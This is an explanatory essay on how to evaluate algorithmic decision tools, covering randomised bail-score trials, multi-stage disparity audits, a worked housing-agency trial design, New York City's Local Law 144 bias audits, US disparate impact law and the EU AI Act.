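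As in drug testing, it makes sense to validate a score on old records before running a trial in a court, because validation costs far less. But a pill works in much the same way from one hospital to the next, while a score's effect depends on the judges who read it. Courts would also need to keep monitoring a score after adopting it, as drug regulators do with approved medicines, because its influence can fade, as it seems to have done in Virginia.

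Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out how a single randomised trial can compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool and the tool alone. The tool produces a recommendation in every case, and court staff show it to the judge in a random half. As in the bail simulation, outcomes are missing for the people the judge detains. These invented figures for two random sets of 1,000 defendants show how the comparison works despite the missing outcomes.

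| | Judge alone | Judge with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released and returned to court | 560 | 590 |
| Released and missed court | 140 | 130 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many of the detained people would have returned. But the two sets were formed at random, so about the same number in each, N, would return if released. The judge alone needlessly detained N − 560 people and the judge with the tool N − 590, so the tool prevented 30 needless detentions, whatever N is. It also prevented ten missed hearings, so it cut mistakes by 40 per 1,000 cases.

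Researchers can do the same subtraction separately for each racial group. It gives the change in needless detentions as a share of everyone in the group, the kind of figure Amsterdam chose for its welfare model. It can't give the false positive rate, because that requires N. Researchers can therefore learn whether a tool widened the gap in needless detentions, but not how big the gap was before.

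People disagree about how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed hearing, and Ben-Michael and colleagues leave this open by giving it a weight, ℓ. The total loss is

missed hearings + ℓ × needless detentions.

Suppose another tool led to 20 more missed hearings and 30 fewer needless detentions. Anyone who sets ℓ above two thirds would consider the tool an improvement, while anyone who sets ℓ lower would consider it worse. The researchers' method identifies which values of ℓ the data rule out for each system, so people with different views on bail can use the same trial.

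Estimating how the tool would do alone is harder, because it never made the decisions. The outcome is on record when the judge released someone the tool would have detained, but it is missing when the judge refused a release the tool recommended. In 89 of Dane County's 943 cases without a printout, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash. Depending on what those 89 people would have done, the comparison between tool and judge could shift by up to 9.4 percentage points in either direction. The other half of the trial narrows this range, because it contains similar people, some of whom the judge released. The narrower range was enough to conclude that the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about missed hearings and new violent crime. A large language model that had played no part in the trial was tested on the same cases and also did worse than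 the judge.

The method relies on several assumptions. One is that a judge's decision in one case does not depend on whether she saw a score in earlier ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests to make this more plausible. Another is that defendants do not learn whether the judge had a score, because knowing this could directly change their behaviour.

The method judges a decision only by what would happen without cash bail. If a defendant would miss court either way, it counts demanding cash as the right decision, even though the demand would not get them to court. The method also includes only one goal, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem, so it would count much of the leniency Virginia's judges show young defendants as error.

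### Following a disparity from step to step

An end-to-end audit compares groups at every stage of an institution's work. The EDPB (2024), the European Union's data protection board, published a checklist for such audits. It covers how an algorithm is trained, how it operates, and the decisions and effects that follow, possibly with a fourth stage for how the algorithm changes over time. Different organisations may be responsible for different stages. According to the EDPB's *AI Auditing* page, Gemma Galdón-Clavell completed the project as an outside expert, and the views in it are not necessarily the board's. She told Computer Weekly that such an audit runs from the choice of training data until a person handles the decision.

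In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell mapped the seven stages and marked where a filter, the software or an analyst's judgment could introduce bias. She compared the candidates with the city's labour force survey to see who was missing. Then she calculated impact ratios between stages, tested them for statistical significance, and repeated the calculation by salary, sector, age and year.

This procedure uses records that an agency already has, so it can start at once and costs much less than a trial. It doesn't work where nobody kept records, and it can find a gap between groups without showing whether the people in them were equally suitable. The funder can also narrow its scope. Galdón-Clavell had identified possible privacy and governance risks, but her funding covered only bias and fairness, so she didn't measure them.

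*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of suitability in a study of child protection in Michigan. The study covers only human decisions, but its method would also work for an AI tool. A hotline screener decides whether a report deserves an investigation, and an investigator then decides whether to recommend foster care. The researchers wanted to compare black and white children who were equally likely to come to harm at home. They measured harm by whether the agency investigated the family again within six months.

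The researchers had no record of what would have happened at home to children placed in foster care, so they used the way Michigan assigns cases. Each call goes to the screener who has waited longest, and investigators take cases in rotation, so chance largely determines who handles a child's case. Some investigators remove very few children, so their cases show what happens at home to nearly all the children assigned to them. The researchers extrapolated from this pattern to a hypothetical investigator who removes nobody, which let them estimate the risk for all black and all white children.

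Among more than 200,000 allegations, screeners sent calls about black children on to investigators 5 percentage points more often than calls about white children with the same risk. A conventional comparison that controls for recorded characteristics showed a gap of only 3.7 points. Investigators then placed black children in foster care 1.7 points more often. Over the whole process, a call about a black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care than one about a white child.

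The researchers divide the final gap between the two stages as follows:

gap in foster care = (gap in screening × placement rate of black children passed on) + (gap in placement × screening rate of white children).

Suppose screeners pass on 65% of calls about black children and 60% of calls about white children, all with the same risk, and investigators place 6% and 4% of those they see. The final rates are 3.9% and 2.4%, a gap of 1.5 points. Screening accounts for 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.3 points, and investigation for 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2 points. (It is equally valid to use the other group's rate in each product, which would make the screeners' share 13% instead of 20%.)

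In the Michigan data, screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of the gap. This is useful to know before buying software, because a tool that made hotline screening perfectly even-handed would still leave more than four fifths of the gap if investigators carried on as before.

Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, simulated an algorithm that could remove the disparity among investigated children by lowering the risk threshold for placing white children by about 4%. Black children would still be over-represented because of the screening stage, and removing the disparity for all calls would take a further reduction of 2%. An auditor who looked only at investigations would therefore approve too small a correction.

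The gap in foster care placement between black and white children was concentrated among those at risk of further harm. In this group, 8.5% of black children and 4.5% of white children went into foster care. Earlier research in Michigan had found that such children did better in care, so the system may have failed the white children by leaving them at home. This is the reason for reducing the disparity by taking more white children from their parents, which seems strange at first. Someone who regards removal chiefly as a harm to families would conclude from the same figures that the system had failed the black children by removing too many of them.

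The method needs records that link every stage, and something close to random assignment at each one. It also starts with the phone call, so it can't detect bias in whom teachers or neighbours report. Records of children's race can also be unreliable. For 9% of white children and 11% of black children, investigators had recorded a different race from the one families gave to schools. The researchers estimate that this mismatch hid about 24% of the disparity in investigators' decisions, although their estimate of the total disparity is imprecise.

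### Mapping the institution before building anything

With all of these methods, somebody has to decide which stages and outcomes to record. System dynamics models how quantities such as a waiting list build up and feed back on one another. In the community-based version, people who live or work inside a system describe the problem, help to draw the feedback loops and decide which remedies to try first. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) and *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) both propose it for machine learning, and the first notes that researchers have used it for maternal and child health, food supply and alcohol abuse.

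Before a city bought patrol software, residents taking part in such an exercise might well draw the loop from the urn model, in which patrols create the records that justify more patrols. They might also add a loop that the engineers had missed, such as one in which people stop calling the police after too many searches. The drawing would not show how strong either effect is, and other residents might draw different loops.

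*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) combines feedback loops with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Lam wants the graphs to let people with opposing politics state precisely where they think bias enters, though the graphs can't determine who is right. For example, someone who believes a credit record fairly reflects a borrower's conduct will want a model that ignores race, while someone who believes the record carries the effects of past discrimination may want a model that uses race to correct for it.

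Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a process for organisations that are about to adopt a tool. A team interviews managers, staff and people the tool may affect, reads policies and logs, and maps how the work is done. The team then writes a Context Brief, which links each concern to something an evaluator can observe. The brief also states whether the evidence can come from the model's outputs alone or requires watching people use the tool.

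Their example is a railway company that wants software to rank applicants for control-room jobs. The team would consider whether the tool saves staff time or creates more work, who benefits, and who takes on new risks. They would also write down how the tool might change decisions. For example, a ranking can influence recruiters through its scores, but also by determining which applications they see first.

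Context specification is the first stage of *CIRCLE* (2026), a longer evaluation cycle. The cycle pairs testers' accounts with transcripts of their use of a system, and monitoring continues after the evaluation ends. Holmes and colleagues allow a language model to do some of the consulting when an organisation can't easily reach people. That would save money, but they also say that informal workarounds and time pressure, which context specification is supposed to find, usually emerge only in direct conversation. Organisations can also consult people and not follow their advice. Amsterdam began its Smart Check pilot more than a year after the city's Participation Council advised it to stop the project.

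### Ranking applications for housing

An invented case shows how the methods could fit together. A regional housing agency has 48 offices, each of which receives 400 applications a year for 100 flats. Applicants write a one-page letter about why they need a home, and housing officers read the letters and choose who gets a flat. The agency wants a language model to rank the applications, but the officers would still choose. About 30% of applicants write in a second language, and last year the officers offered flats to 21.5% of them and to 26.5% of other applicants.

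The agency would be combining methods that differ a lot in how far anyone has tested them.

| Method | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Three layers (Weidinger and colleagues) | Many tests at single layers; the combined framework is a proposal |
| Duties for providers and deployers (Raman and colleagues) | Proposal |
| Judge alone, tool alone, judge with tool (Ben-Michael and colleagues) | A working court in Dane County |
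| End-to-end audit (Galdón-Clavell) | A working employment agency in Barcelona |
| Dividing a disparity between stages (Baron and colleagues) | Human decisions in Michigan; algorithmic rules only in simulation |
| Community-based system dynamics | Health and food projects; a proposal for machine learning |
| Context specification (Holmes and colleagues) | Proposal, with an illustrative case |

The agency begins by talking to officers, tenants, interpreters and people it turned down last year. People repeatedly worry that the model may rank fluent letters higher and that officers may stop reading after the first page of the list. The agency plans to measure both.

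| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Officers without the ranking, in the same year, plus each office's figures from the year before |
| Randomised unit | The office: 24 see the ranking and 24 don't |
| Outcome for the model | How far an application moves when an interpreter rewrites it with the same facts |
| Outcomes for decisions | The gap in offers; how far down the list officers read |
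| Later outcomes | Homelessness among everyone who applied; who applies the following year |
| Follow-up | 12 months for offers, 24 months for homelessness |
| Grounds for withdrawal | The gap in offers widens by 5 points or more, and the 95% range excludes zero |

The agency runs the rewriting test before launch. If better English moves the typical application up by fifty places, it can stop there without a trial.

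Randomising individual applicants would be simpler, but applicants compete for the same flats. If the ranking moved one family up, another family in the comparison group would lose its place, and comparing the groups would count a single change twice. Randomising offices avoids this as long as the agency counts people under the office where they first applied, even if they later apply at another.

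The model also ranks applications at the comparison offices, where officers can't see its rankings. Researchers can then find cases where the model and the officers differ, and estimate a range for how well the model would do alone.

The housing agency has the court's problem in reverse. It learns whether applicants would have become homeless without a flat only when it turns them down. The same subtraction solves this. Suppose an office has 100 flats and 400 applicants, 60 of whom would become homeless without a flat. Officers alone give flats to 35 of the 60, so 25 become homeless and the other 65 flats go to people who would have coped. If officers with the ranking give flats to 40 of the 60, then 20 become homeless and 60 flats go to people who would have coped. Both kinds of mistake fall by five. When the number of flats is fixed, they always change by the same amount, so people can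 see which system prevents more homelessness without agreeing on ℓ.

Withdrawal would be justified if, for example, the offices with the ranking made offers to 18% of second-language applicants and 28% of the rest, a gap of 10 points, while the gap elsewhere stayed at 5 points. Across the 24 offices, about 100 fewer second-language households would then get a flat each year.

### Cost, delay and small groups

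Randomising offices makes the trial less precise, because offices differ from one another for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. If the gap in offers varies between offices with a standard deviation of 5 points, a one-year trial in all 48 would measure the change to within about 4 points. A two-year trial in 24 offices would cover as many applications, but its margin of error would be about 5 points, because running a trial for longer doesn't average out the differences between offices. An agency with only six offices would be better off joining with other agencies than running a longer trial.

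Smaller groups are harder to protect. In the 48-office trial, the margin is about 5 points for a group that makes up 10% of applicants and about 9 for one that makes up 2%. Galdón-Clavell had the same difficulty in Barcelona, where her figures on non-binary candidates came from a sample of 285. The agency could pool several years of data, or have someone read every rejected application from a very small group. If neither is possible, it should report the effect on that group as unknown. It should also let applicants state their own group before anyone sees the ranking, given what happened with investigators' records in Michigan.

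The extra cost depends on how the agency would have introduced the model anyway. It probably couldn't train staff in 48 offices at once, so choosing at random which offices go first adds little to it. The drawback is that half the region may wait a year for a helpful model or spend a year with a harmful one. Setting a limit on harm and checking it every few months would shorten the time offices spend with a harmful model, but early figures vary a lot, so a strict limit would sometimes stop a good tool by chance.

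Delay is a bigger problem with language models than with a printed score. The vendor may replace the model several times in 24 months, and the final report would then describe a version that nobody uses. The agency could require the vendor to keep one version throughout the trial. Afterwards it could repeat the rewriting test, which takes days, at each update and run another trial only if the rankings had changed a great deal.

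Some effects would spread between offices whatever the agency did. Once applicants hear that software reads their letters, many will use a chatbot to improve them, even when applying to offices where nobody uses the ranking. Officers everywhere would then learn less about an applicant from a fluent letter, and comparing the two sets of offices would miss this change. Comparing the number and style of letters before and after the announcement would give some idea of it, with the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after study.

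### When people disagree about the outcome

Part of the disagreement over the housing model is factual. An officer may believe that second-language applicants get fewer flats because they have less need, while an interpreter believes that their letters understate their need. The agency can check by visiting a random sample of first- and second-language applicants and assessing their need without using the letters. That would show which of the two causal graphs, in Lam's sense, is closer to the truth.

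The agency has to decide whether a flat should go to the family in the greatest need or the one that has waited longest, since no visit can show which is right. It should decide in public before the results arrive, because afterwards each side will favour whichever outcome supports its position.

The hardest result would be a mixed one, in which the offices with the ranking each prevent five more cases of homelessness, about 120 a year in total, but the gap in offers widens by 5 points. The agency's own rule would require it to withdraw the model, and about 120 more households a year would then become homeless. If it kept the model, about 100 second-language households a year would continue to lose flats they would otherwise have had. If the rewriting test had indicated that fluency was the cause, the agency could try having interpreters summarise every letter in the same plain format before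 the model ranks it. It would take another year to find out whether that narrows the gap and keeps the benefit.

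## What laws require to be measured

The housing agency in the invented example chose to measure offers and homelessness, which is more than most laws on such tools require. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

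### What a New York audit computes

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies what an auditor must calculate. If a tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool scores people, the auditor uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone in the data.

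Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio for a tool. In one of the department's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The employer could still use the tool after publishing those figures.

These are mostly local fairness metrics. A selection rate can include an early decision, such as whom the employer interviewed after using the tool, but the auditor doesn't have to follow applicants as far as a job offer. A scoring rate may not match any decision. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, made up of 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

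How an employer uses a tool does affect whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. As Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*, two employers could therefore use identical models and only one would need an audit. Employers may also misjudge how much weight they give a tool. In the experiment on choosing CVs, people made every decision themselves, but when the tool was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. An employer whose reviewers did the same could sincerely describe the tool as one factor among several.

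### How pooled data can pass

An employer may publish an audit of data pooled from many employers, provided it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same tool. The tool selects half of each group at nine of them, but at the tenth it selects 500 men and 250 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.50 at the tenth employer and 0.95 in the pooled data, and all ten can publish the 0.95.

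There is a good reason to allow pooling. If a tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, an auditor needs about 190 applicants from each group before the difference is statistically significant, and many employers don't have that many for one job. But the rule doesn't require an employer to publish its own figures beside the pooled ones.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. They often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same analyses. The rule also allows test data when there isn't enough real data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.

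Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects half of the white applicants and 50 of 100 black applicants, for a ratio of 1.00, but another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 were black and rejected, the true ratio would be 0.67. Under extreme assumptions of this kind, Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure is 28% if they assume that the applicants with missing information had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

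### What employers published

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These low numbers don't prove that employers were breaking the law. An employer without an audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have an audit that it prefers to hide, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. (Galdón-Clavell later cited the result as 5% of covered employers, but nobody knows how many employers the law covers.)

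Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios (2.3%) in the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The two results can be reconciled because each of the 13 reports had about 30 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios fall below 0.8 at random, about half of all reports that long will contain at least one.

Some low ratios come from tiny groups. One of the city's examples gives Native American women a ratio of 0.789, based on 17 applicants, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids false alarms, but those groups then learn very little from the audit. Employers had used this exemption to omit 20% of the ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues examined, mostly those for Indigenous people.

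The published ratios probably also make the tools look better than they are. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the fine for a violation is $500 to $1,500. Fines can accumulate daily, but only if somebody notices the violation.

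### Enforcement in New York

New York City rarely found problems in the first two years of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit in which the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. It found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI.

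The department agreed to most of the recommendations, and it now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the early priorities of the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, and predicts more investigations that rely on data. Better enforcement would lead to more published audits with fewer errors, but the audits would still measure the same things.

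The city requires even less for tools outside hiring. It relies on its agencies to report which AI systems they use, according to City & State New York (2026), and its annual list reached a record length in March 2026. Researchers can use such a list to find systems to study, but it doesn't show how a tool has changed anyone's decisions.

### Disparate impact cases

Federal employment law can cover more of an employer's decisions. The guidelines that set out the four-fifths rule apply it to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues tested pymetrics' positions one at a time. The guidelines also start with the whole selection process for each job. If that process shows no adverse impact, federal agencies don't normally examine its separate steps.

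The Supreme Court refused to let employers use this as a defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A written test for promotion had passed 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates, but the employer then promoted a larger share of the black candidates (22.9%) than of the white ones (13.5%). The Court held that the black employees who had failed the test could still sue, because promoting other black employees did nothing for them. An employer whose recruiters compensate for a biased tool could face the same claim from the people the tool rejected.

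Once an applicant shows that a particular practice causes a significant disparity, the case depends on the employer's business reason for the practice and then on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Local Law 144 doesn't require this comparison with alternatives. Suppose a screening model with an impact ratio of 0.7 replaced recruiters whose ratio was 0.6. The applicant couldn't offer the recruiters as a less discriminatory alternative, but could offer another model that predicts performance equally well and has a ratio of 0.9.

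The federal government has largely turned against such cases. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, told agencies to give them low priority. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on the guidelines called them unconstitutional and proposed three changes, according to Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*:

- Courts should presume that a practice is related to the job, and an employer should only have to show that it is rational, convenient or helpful.
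- The applicant should have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not some other practice or outside factor.
- The applicant's alternative should have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

The second change would make it hard to challenge a tool that people use alongside their own judgment. An applicant with evidence like Barcelona's, which can't separate the platform's effect from the analysts', would probably lose.

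The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, and neither it nor the executive order repealed the statute, so applicants can still sue. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Mobley v. Workday* as a test of whether a software vendor can itself face discrimination claims. New York's audits could continue unchanged if the employment commission withdraws its guidelines, because the city's rule contains its own formula and has no threshold.

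### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems used in employment as high-risk, along with many used in public benefits, credit and criminal justice. Galdón-Clavell, citing the European Commission, reports that an agreement in May 2026 postponed the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. She also notes that EU law has no numerical threshold like four-fifths. The Act, as adopted in 2024, instead relies on procedures, which it divides between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it.

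| Duty | Who carries it out | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it, deployer assigns trained people | Whether a person can understand, override or stop the system |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and certain lenders and insurers | Who the system will affect, how it could harm them, and what the deployer will do about it |
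| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | How the system performs throughout its life, partly from deployers' data |

The impact assessment comes closest to covering the institution. The deployer has to describe the process in which it will use the system, the people likely to be affected, and the arrangements for oversight and complaints. A public employment agency would have to answer several questions that the Dutch agency UWV left open in its tender. But the deployer writes the assessment before first using the system, so it is a forecast. It doesn't have to include a trial or a comparison with officials' earlier decisions. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to write one.

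Post-market monitoring takes place while the system is in use, but the provider often can't easily see the system's effects. It can monitor its own rankings thoroughly and still know nothing about job offers. In Barcelona, the agency didn't systematically find out whom employers hired, so it couldn't have passed this information on to the vendor.

Article 14, which sets out the oversight duty, warns that people may rely too much on a system's output and requires that the deployer's staff be able to disregard it. However, it doesn't set a test of whether they actually do. An agency could formally comply even if its reviewers accepted every recommendation, or overrode the system more often for one group than for another.

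### Whether narrow audits are worth having

A short list of ratios would have revealed the biased recommendations in the CV experiment, and it is also more practical than these broader duties. The calculations are simple enough to automate, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software built to do so. Outsiders can also check the results. New York's state auditors found their 17 potential problems in documents that the companies had already posted, and they would have found it harder to judge whether a written assessment of fundamental rights was good enough.

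In practice, even the ratios have been less clear than their formula. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm and what evidence to collect. Auditors may also leave out some periods of past data if they disclose the omission.

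A narrow audit can also give false reassurance. News outlets described Local Law 144 as making companies prove that their software wasn't sexist or racist, and one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias. An applicant deciding whether to avoid the tool would need to know how biased the human reviewers are, but no law requires employers to disclose this.

Many of these faults have fairly simple remedies. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and would require employers to report on the alternative to the tool as well. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a central public archive of audits. Employers could also publish their own ratios, for each job and for final offers, beside the pooled ones. This would use the same arithmetic to audit the employer's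 decisions as well as the tool's outputs, although small employers would often have too few applicants for a reliable result.

Stricter audits would also lead some employers to stop using their tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some had already done so without any enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether its New York applicants get fairer treatment depends on the people who now screen them, and Local Law 144 does not require an audit of those people's decisions.
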